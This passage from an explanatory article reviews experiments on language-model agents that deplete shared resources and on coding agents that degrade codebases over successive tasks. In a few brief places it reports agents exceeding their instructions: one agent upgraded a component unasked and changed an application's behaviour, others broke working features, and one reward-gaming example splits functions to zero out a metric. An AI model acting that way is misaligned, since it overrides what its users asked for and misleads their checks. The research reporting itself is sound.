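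Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim without communication, using a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They changed only the reasoning steps that the prompt asked for. The table gives averages over the three scenarios, with 50 games in each.

| What the agent does before choosing | Share of the 12 rounds that the pool lasted | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Considers the current situation and acts | 26.5% | 155 |
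| Predicts the others' next actions and responds | 32.2% | 207 |
| Tests hypotheses about the others' strategies | 46.5% | 262 |
| Rejects any choice that rests on an arbitrary convention | 59.2% | 342 |
| Works out from the shared situation how to divide the pool | 85.2% | 400 |

The agents in the first row often calculated their harvest as if each were the only user. They worked out how much they could take and still have the pool grow back to 100, and arrived at half the pool. That is correct for a sole owner, but five agents who each ask for half are asking for two and a half times what the pool holds. Agents that predicted the others' behaviour expected heavy harvesting and tried to harvest first. With one method of this kind, the group emptied the pool in the first round of every pollution game.

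Theory of Scene, the method in the last row, has each agent recognise that what it takes is lost to the others, then divide the sustainable harvest by the number of agents. In the 120-round fishing games, this kept the pool full until the final sell-off, while groups using the two next-best methods depleted theirs earlier.

The mistake of dividing up the whole pool ended half of the pasture runs by round 12 and half of the pollution runs by round 28. If the chance of this mistake is the same in every round, it is about 5.6% per round in the pasture scenario and 2.4% in the pollution scenario. The chance of getting through 120 rounds is then about 0.1% and 5%, respectively. Even a low error rate per round is therefore unsafe when one mistake destroys the stock. A check outside the model that blocks any total catch above half the pool would prevent this error.

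### Four agents and an energy reserve

The July 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues shows more precisely when depletion starts. Four copies of one model play households that share an energy reserve. By day, each household has 7.25 kWh to spare, which it can store in its own battery or give to the reserve. At night, it needs 10 kWh but can switch off up to 3 kWh of that use. After using its battery, it is 2.75 kWh short, so the four households need 11 kWh from the reserve every night. Expensive grid power covers whatever the reserve can't supply.

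The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30. It regrows along the same logistic curve as the fish in the worked example, so regrowth peaks when it is half full. Heavy use slowly reduces its capacity. The researchers kept demand at 11 kWh and varied the growth rate, giving peak regrowth of 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round. In another condition, they raised both demand and regrowth to test whether slow recovery was the problem.

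GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 were each tested in ten runs of 24 rounds per condition. The agents could not communicate and did not know how long the run would last. They were told to keep their own electricity supply going and warned that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower its future capacity for everyone.

The main result is the reserve gap, the average shortfall below the half-full level as a share of that level. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below half of its current capacity. The lower rows of the table show the researchers' calculations of what self-interested users with a given discount factor γ per round would do.

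| | Demand at or below peak regrowth | 10% above | 20% above | 20% above, fast regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 to 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Calculated users, γ = 0.90 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Calculated users, γ = 0.92 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Calculated users, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

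All three models preserved the reserve as long as regrowth could cover demand, so the prompt alone did not make them drain it. When demand was 10% above peak regrowth, the average reserve fell below half between rounds 8 and 12. When demand was 20% above, it fell below half between rounds 5 and 7, and in 29 of the 30 runs the reserve ended up practically empty, first reaching that level between rounds 14 and 20 on average. The agents then needed the grid, and they used at least 93% of their grid power in rounds 13 to 24. This overuse was steady and began early, unlike the last-day sale in the fishery.

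The agents could have avoided emptying the reserve with a small cut in demand. When demand was 20% above peak regrowth, the nightly shortfall was 11 − 9.17 = 1.83 kWh, or about 0.46 kWh per household. If each household had switched off that much of its 3 kWh of flexible demand, the reserve would have held roughly steady, apart from slow wear. Once the reserve was empty, each household was short of 2.75 kWh every night.

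### What "impatient" means here

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups "behave like impatient optimisers". This describes how the reserve changed over time, not how much the models themselves discount the future. A failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern.

An even simpler explanation for Grok's results is a rule that involves no weighing of the present against the future. Each household stores all its spare power, never switches anything off and requests whatever it still lacks. With the paper's equations and settings, this rule gives reserve gaps of about 0.36, 0.58 and 0.72 in the three scarce conditions, the same as Grok's to two decimals. When demand is 20% above peak regrowth, the rule empties the reserve in round 14, and Grok's runs first emptied it in round 14.3 on average.

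The condition with fast regrowth is also evidence against a fixed discount factor. A developer who inferred γ = 0.90 from the other conditions would expect the models to drain the reserve much less when it regrew quickly, but all three drained it more.

GPT and Gemini held back somewhat, but not enough. The design made holding back harder than necessary, because the agents saw the current reserve and the next inflow but no history, so they couldn't see a downward trend, and they had instructions to limit the demand they switched off. The calculated users are also an imperfect comparison, since they plan for an endless run, follow fixed rules, and come from a search that stopped when it could find no change that would benefit any one user by more than about 5%.

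The experiment shows that agents can follow a reasonable instruction in every round and still cause a shortage that they then suffer themselves. Testing one reply at a time would have missed this.

### Foresight and coordination

If an agent that has a stock to itself still depletes it, other users can't be the cause. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this with one agent at a time, over 100 steps and ten runs per model. The stock can hold 20 units. If P is the stock and h the harvest, the next stock is

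min(20, (P − h + 1)^1.1)

Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed regrowth, while GPT-4o mini took too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini began to repeat harvests of 2, 3 and 4 when the stock was at about 12 units. It continued to the end, averaging 3 per step, even after the stock had filled up and could have supplied 5 per step indefinitely. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the model was copying its earlier answers, all of which were in its prompt.

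Both models were small and are now old, and the paper mostly describes individual runs. The stock also can't die out, because the formula leaves one unit even after the agent has taken everything. *BioBlue* therefore shows weak planning by single agents but doesn't test whether they would avoid an irreversible loss.

In another of its tasks, the agent had to keep two quantities near a target of 100. GPT-4o mini often managed this for a while and then began to push one of them up without limit, in one run to almost 11,000 above the target. The models were given the rules and the results of every earlier step. A ten-step test would have missed many of these failures, which is a reason to test for longer.

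Giving agents unequal power is another way to separate the two causes. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles each round up to that limit. Each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves, so the remaining stock adds to its score immediately. When the agents had equal power, GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o and two smaller models each kept the pool going for 12 rounds in all five runs, while o4-mini did so in two.

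Borah then made one agent a king, who moved last, saw what the others had taken and could take everything left. GPT-5's pool now collapsed in every run, after 3.8 rounds on average. The four agents together earned 185, compared with 925 when they were equal. Even all 185 would have been less than the 231 that each agent would get from an equal split of 925. Because the king knew what the others had taken each round, the collapse looks more like poor foresight than a failure to coordinate. GPT-4o, an older model, kept the pool going in all five runs as king. In the two surviving games that Borah shows in detail, one with GPT-4o and one with o3, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share.

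The GovSim agents that each asked for half the pool are the clearest case of failed coordination, since they understood regrowth correctly. It is unclear whether failed coordination also caused the depletion of the energy reserve. Repeating that experiment with one agent controlling all four households would help, because any remaining depletion could not come from a conflict between users.

### A comparison with people

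People have done better than language models in a similar setting. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025), groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents harvested apples from six shared trees. Apples regrew faster on fuller trees, and a tree that lost its last apple was permanently lost. A programmed player harvested greedily throughout, and the researchers removed some apples at random up to three times per game.

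The GPT-4 groups tended to use up all the apples within a game's 250 steps, while people usually left some. The researchers suggest that people spared the last apple on a tree and the GPT-4 agents did not. They then gave only the human groups a harder game, with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth. On average, about 60% of the trees and a quarter of the apples remained.

No language model played the long version, so this was not a side-by-side test. The people also saw the orchard on a screen, whereas GPT-4 received a written summary of its surroundings, which may explain some of its mistakes. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the gap may be smaller now.

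### What helped

Communication helped the GPT-4 groups in the orchard more than it helped people, who already did well without it. Both people and GPT-4 agents mostly used it to report what they saw and seldom to make or check agreements. Talking did not reliably prevent starvation in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), which used a version of GovSim where each of five agents needs 7 fish a round to stay in the game. Groups that could talk but not make laws got through 12 rounds without anyone starving in only 52.5% of runs, even though a full lake could supply 50 fish a round and they needed only 35.

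Rehm let other groups write laws, such as catch limits, as short computer programs and vote on them. Their success rate was 75%. The difference is promising but uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant after correction for the study's six comparisons. Each figure covers 40 runs, five for each of eight models.

The laws did little when fish were scarce. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity fell to 56, which can supply 28 fish a round, enough for four agents. One of the 40 groups with laws survived without starvation, and none of the groups without laws did. The agents often proposed removing members but voted down nearly every proposal that named who would go. When one agent could pass laws alone, 15% of groups succeeded. A shared store of 100 units at the start raised the success rate to 27.5%, mostly because the agents voted to share it out. This is a reason for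 developers to build up a buffer before a shortage and to agree on cuts before anyone knows whom they will affect.

Longer reasoning gave mixed results. It raised success in Rehm's harshest version to 27.5%. In the energy experiment, it cut Gemini's reserve gap from 0.46 to 0.10 but made no significant difference for GPT or Grok. What agents reason about seems to matter more than how long they reason. Yuan and colleagues got their large improvement from prompts that directed the agents' attention to how the pool was divided, and Piatti and colleagues got theirs from a prompt about what would happen if everyone did the same.

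Showing agents how much of a stock is left can also help them conserve it. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in a war game depleted a shared biosphere less when they could see how much of it remained. The researchers had falsely told the agents that green energy would make the biosphere regrow. But seeing the stock isn't enough, since the energy agents saw the reserve before every decision and still drained it.

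### Time preference and stronger models

To measure how language models weigh the future, Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. They reported in 2024 that both models were less patient than people, and that they seemed more patient in some languages, such as German and Mandarin, than in others. Because the discount rate implied by these choices changes with the language, it is a poor basis for predicting how an agent will treat an aquifer.

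Rehm's votes give a less direct sign that delay matters. In a controlled test, agents approved a law that immediately removed a named member in 8% of votes. Approval rose to 55% when the law named no one and delayed the removal to a later round. Leaving out the name explains little of this increase, because an immediate removal without a name passed in only 15% of votes in a follow-up. But the later removal also depended on a future crisis, so the agents may have thought it would never happen. Neither study measures how a model trades a harvest today against a larger one later.

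None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Two of the three models in the energy experiment are small, inexpensive versions, and the most capable model in Borah's main results is GPT-5, from 2025. Stronger models should make fewer mistakes such as dividing up the whole pool. They are much less certain to show more restraint, since GPT-5 preserved the pool when it was among equals but destroyed it when it was in the role of king.

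## What coding agents do to the codebases they extend

Many software projects already rely on coding agents, which use language models to write and change software. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), a study of open-source projects that adopted such agents, cites a finding that maintainers accept 84% of the changes agents propose. The ease of changing a codebase (all of a program's source files) is a stock that hasty changes run down and tidying restores. Programmers call the accumulated shortfall technical debt.

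Developers usually score a coding agent by running tests, which are small programs that check whether the software does what it should. An agent whose code passes every current test gets a full score, even if that code makes the next change harder.

### How SlopCodeBench works

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026, revised May 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems. Each problem has three to eight stages, called checkpoints, with 196 in all. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and its code from the previous one, but no record of its earlier reasoning. The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, so the agent decides how to organise the code. It never sees the tests, which also recheck features from earlier checkpoints.

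In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The tool handles only Python at first, then JavaScript and C++, and by the last checkpoint also Go, Rust and Java. An agent that has scattered Python-specific code throughout the program has to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint.

Orlanski and colleagues measure the condition of the code in two ways. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions (a function is a named block of code that does one job). Each function f has a mass

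mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where SLOC is its number of lines and CC, the cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through it, roughly the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. Then

erosion = (mass of all functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and ten 16-line functions with a complexity of 3 each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a mass of 12 each, so erosion is 200/320, or 63%. If the agent adds a feature by extending the large function to 144 lines and a complexity of 30, erosion rises to 75%. If it instead puts about the same amount of code into three new small functions, erosion falls to 56%.

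The other measure is verbosity:

verbosity = (lines that are wasteful or duplicated) / (all lines)

A line counts as wasteful if it matches one of 137 patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

### How the code changed

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function of a program written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had written nearly identical code for each of seven settings instead of writing one shared helper. Across all models, the average cost of a checkpoint grew by a factor of 2.2 from the first to the last.

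Much of the deteriorating code was also faulty. GPT 5.5, the best model, passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model did so at every checkpoint of any problem.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured the histories of 473 Python projects written mostly by people. Erosion rose in 53% of these projects, and its average level was 0.34, half the agents' 0.68. Verbosity trends differed less, since 68% of the human projects also became more verbose. Erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but the steps are not equivalent, because an agent's step adds a large feature to a new program, while a human step is the interval between two sampled changes to a project that may be many years old.

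Orlanski and colleagues then tried two prompts meant to improve quality. One told the agent to avoid common faults such as oversized functions and needless checks, and the other told it to plan first and tidy up afterwards. The table gives averages over all checkpoints.

| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints with every test passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Plain | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
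| | Avoid faults | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Plain | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Avoid faults | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | Plain | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Avoid faults | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts made the agents' code cleaner at the start, but it generally still deteriorated at about the same rate. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved over the run when it was given the prompt to avoid faults. Correctness fell in five of the six comparisons and stayed the same in the other.

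### Whether erosion measures the stock

Erosion may be a poor measure of how hard a codebase is to change, because it predicted little about how often agents failed or how much they spent at the next checkpoint. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, erosion had a correlation of −0.02 with the next checkpoint's pass rate and 0.17 with its cost. The latter accounts for about 3% of the variation in cost. The number of lines was a much stronger predictor of both, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. Much of the 2.2-fold rise in cost may therefore come simply from agents having to read longer programs.

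The prompts provide a stronger test because they changed erosion directly. When GPT 5.5 was prompted to avoid faults, its erosion fell by more than half, but the model passed every test at only 18 checkpoints instead of 29, and each checkpoint cost 11% more. The extra tidying may explain the higher cost, and the benefit may take more than a few checkpoints to appear. Still, these results don't suggest that lower erosion made later work easier.

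Erosion is a proxy for the stock, and an agent rewarded for lowering it could do so without improving anything. In the example above, splitting the large function into three at arbitrary points would bring every function below the threshold and reduce erosion to zero.

### The same task from two starting points

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss more directly in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and gave agents each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the agent's own code for the earlier changes. This is close to a continuation test, except that the agent inherits its own work instead of handing it to a fixed successor.

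Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 such pairs. Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The table uses a stricter standard, which also requires the tests for all earlier changes to pass.

| The agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Success from the developers' code | Success from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
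| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Nearly all the loss came from code that was already broken. Agents seldom repaired an inherited fault, and sometimes they copied it. In one project, an agent split a text into lines in a way that lost the line endings, then reused the method for the next task. Where the inherited code passed all earlier tests, the agents did about as well as they did with the developers' code. After excluding tasks that earlier changes had solved, Pan and colleagues could rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point on the stricter standard.

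Part of the loss also comes from the experiment's design. The agents could not see the tests, and 26% of the inherited failures involved missing or mismatched names, some of which only the developers' version would have contained. In another 28%, the agent had produced no valid change. A company that runs its old tests after every change would catch many of these failures before the next task began.

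The result is encouraging for agents that keep all tests passing, but it covers only short sequences of changes. The typical project had about 1,700 lines, the typical human change altered 17 of them, and no agent built on more than two of its own earlier changes. Structural damage may take longer to build up.

An agent's change can also pass its tests but cause failures in later tasks. In a scheduling library, an agent had to make the code work with Python 3. The developer had defined some missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Code added later relied on the shared definitions, and at the third task 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version.

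### Longer sequences

A drop in scores over a long sequence doesn't by itself show that the code has become harder to change. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-STEPS, a set of 168 tasks made up of 963 real change requests. It compares agents that started each request from clean human code with agents that worked through the requests in order, keeping both their own code and their memory of the conversation. It reports that isolated tests overstate ability by as much as 20 percentage points. On a subset of 80 requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 53 in isolation and 35 in sequence.

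However, when another model classified Sonnet's 45 failures in the sequential runs, it attributed 20 to confusion with earlier requests. In one case, the agent saw old test results and started work on a request it had already finished. Those 20 failures could account for the whole drop of 18, even if the code was perfect. Starting a new conversation for each request might prevent much of the drop.

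Shastry and colleagues also found that agents' code became more complex than the developers' code for the same requests. In one project, Gemini 3 Pro completed all seven requests, but an automatic estimate of its technical debt rose sharply at the end. This estimate is again a surrogate, and the study did not test whether it predicted later failures.

In SWE-CI, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the later consequences into the score itself. The agents start from an old version of a project and have up to 20 rounds to make it pass the tests of a version that is, on average, 233 days newer. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another changes the code. If n(c) is the number of tests that version c passes, c₀ is the starting version and c* the target, progress is

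a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c*) − n(c₀))

If the code passes fewer tests than at the start, the loss is divided by n(c₀) instead. The score over N rounds is

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ

Here γ is at least 1, so later rounds count at least as much as earlier ones, the opposite of a discount factor. Suppose one agent reaches 0.6 in the first round and stays there for the next two, while another reaches 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The first agent scores 0.60 whatever the value of γ, while the second scores 0.57 with γ = 1 and 0.67 with γ = 2.

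This rewards an agent for writing code that it can still improve in later rounds. It does not separate the effect of tidy code from the effect of skill at hard tasks. As usual, it also does not test how easy the final version is to extend, because nobody has to work on that version.

Most of the 20 models broke at least one working feature in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, broke no working features in more than half of the tasks. On solved tasks, all 20 models did worse than the human developers on a standard maintainability index, although 15 did better on surface style.

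The newest results come from *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026), which tested nine models on 69 projects, each with 5 to 15 large steps that build on the agent's own code. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, passed 56.8% of steps but completed every step in only 18.5% of runs. Across all models, agents passed 70% of the steps that followed a success and 14% of those that followed a failure.

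Inherited faults probably explain some of that difference. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash detected a result that contradicted the documentation but accepted it because the inherited code did the same. But hard projects also produce failures one after another, whatever the condition of the code. Zeng and colleagues plan to separate the two explanations by running the later steps from correct reference code, which they have not yet done.

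### Evidence from real projects

Field studies follow projects for longer and include the people who work on them. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor (807 of them, according to *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, 2026) with similar projects that did not. Development sped up considerably, but only temporarily. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 41%, and both increases persisted. The study also found that these increases slowed later development, which is the most direct evidence in this section that agents can run down a stock that matters.

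*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) examined the introduction of GitHub Copilot, an earlier assistant that suggests code as people type. Projects in the languages it supported added 17.7% more lines of code, while rework per proposed change, a sign of technical debt, rose by only 2.4%.

These results seem to conflict with those of Pan and colleagues, who found no measurable disadvantage in agent code that passes its tests. The field studies cover older tools, longer periods and human readers, who may find convoluted code harder to work with than agents do. They also cannot fully rule out that their results reflect other differences between projects that adopt AI tools and those that do not. The Cursor data end in mid-2025, and the study notes that later tools might fix the problem.

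### Rewarding what comes next

These benchmarks tested finished models, so they cannot show whether training on later results would produce more maintainable code. Chen and colleagues suspect that training already affects maintainability, because models from the same company tended to move up or down the ranking together as γ rose.

One possible training reward is the result of a continuation test, in which a fixed agent handles several follow-up requests. Three follow-ups at GPT 5.5's average of $1.51 each would roughly quadruple the cost of a training task. The requests would have to be unpredictable. Pan and colleagues found that an earlier change helped most when it had already touched the functions the next task needed, so an agent that could guess the follow-ups would prepare only for those.

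With a reward that is easier to compute, a task would count as done only if all earlier tests still pass. This would address the largest loss Pan and colleagues measured, but not a case like the scheduling library.

### If rewriting becomes cheap

Better agents will be able to rewrite a bad codebase for very little money, and a common reply is that none of this will therefore matter much. This is partly right, because the cost of a rewrite limits the loss. Suppose poor structure adds $2 to the cost of every future change and a clean rewrite costs $100. The loss need not exceed $100, because a team that expects more than 50 changes can save money by rewriting at the start. If agents become ten times cheaper, this limit falls to $10.

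There is some support for this. In SWE-CI, newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company. In SlopCodeBench, GPT 5.5 built and extended a whole program for about $8 on average. But newer models do not always write tidier code. Average erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49 between GPT 5.2 Codex and GPT 5.5, while it rose from 0.70 to 0.76 between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

Correctness is a bigger obstacle to rewriting code than price. A rewrite has to preserve everything that users depend on, including undocumented behaviour. A 10% chance of introducing a fault that costs $5,000 adds $500 to the expected cost, and cheaper computing does not reduce that. The closest test is the set of migration tasks in Multi-step SWE, where agents must move an old application to newer software in stages without changing what it does. The best models completed 19% of these runs. In one run,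 GPT-6 Astra upgraded a component without being asked and changed how the application handled two web requests. In another, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reversed it.

For a small program with thorough tests, the reply is convincing, and a developer can reasonably accept untidy code. The reply is much weaker for a large system whose tests cover only part of what it does. In such a system, the tests and the written record of what the software must do are the part of the stock most worth protecting, because an easy rewrite depends on them. A developer should keep the old tests where the agent cannot edit them, run them after every change, and add a new one whenever a fault gets through.
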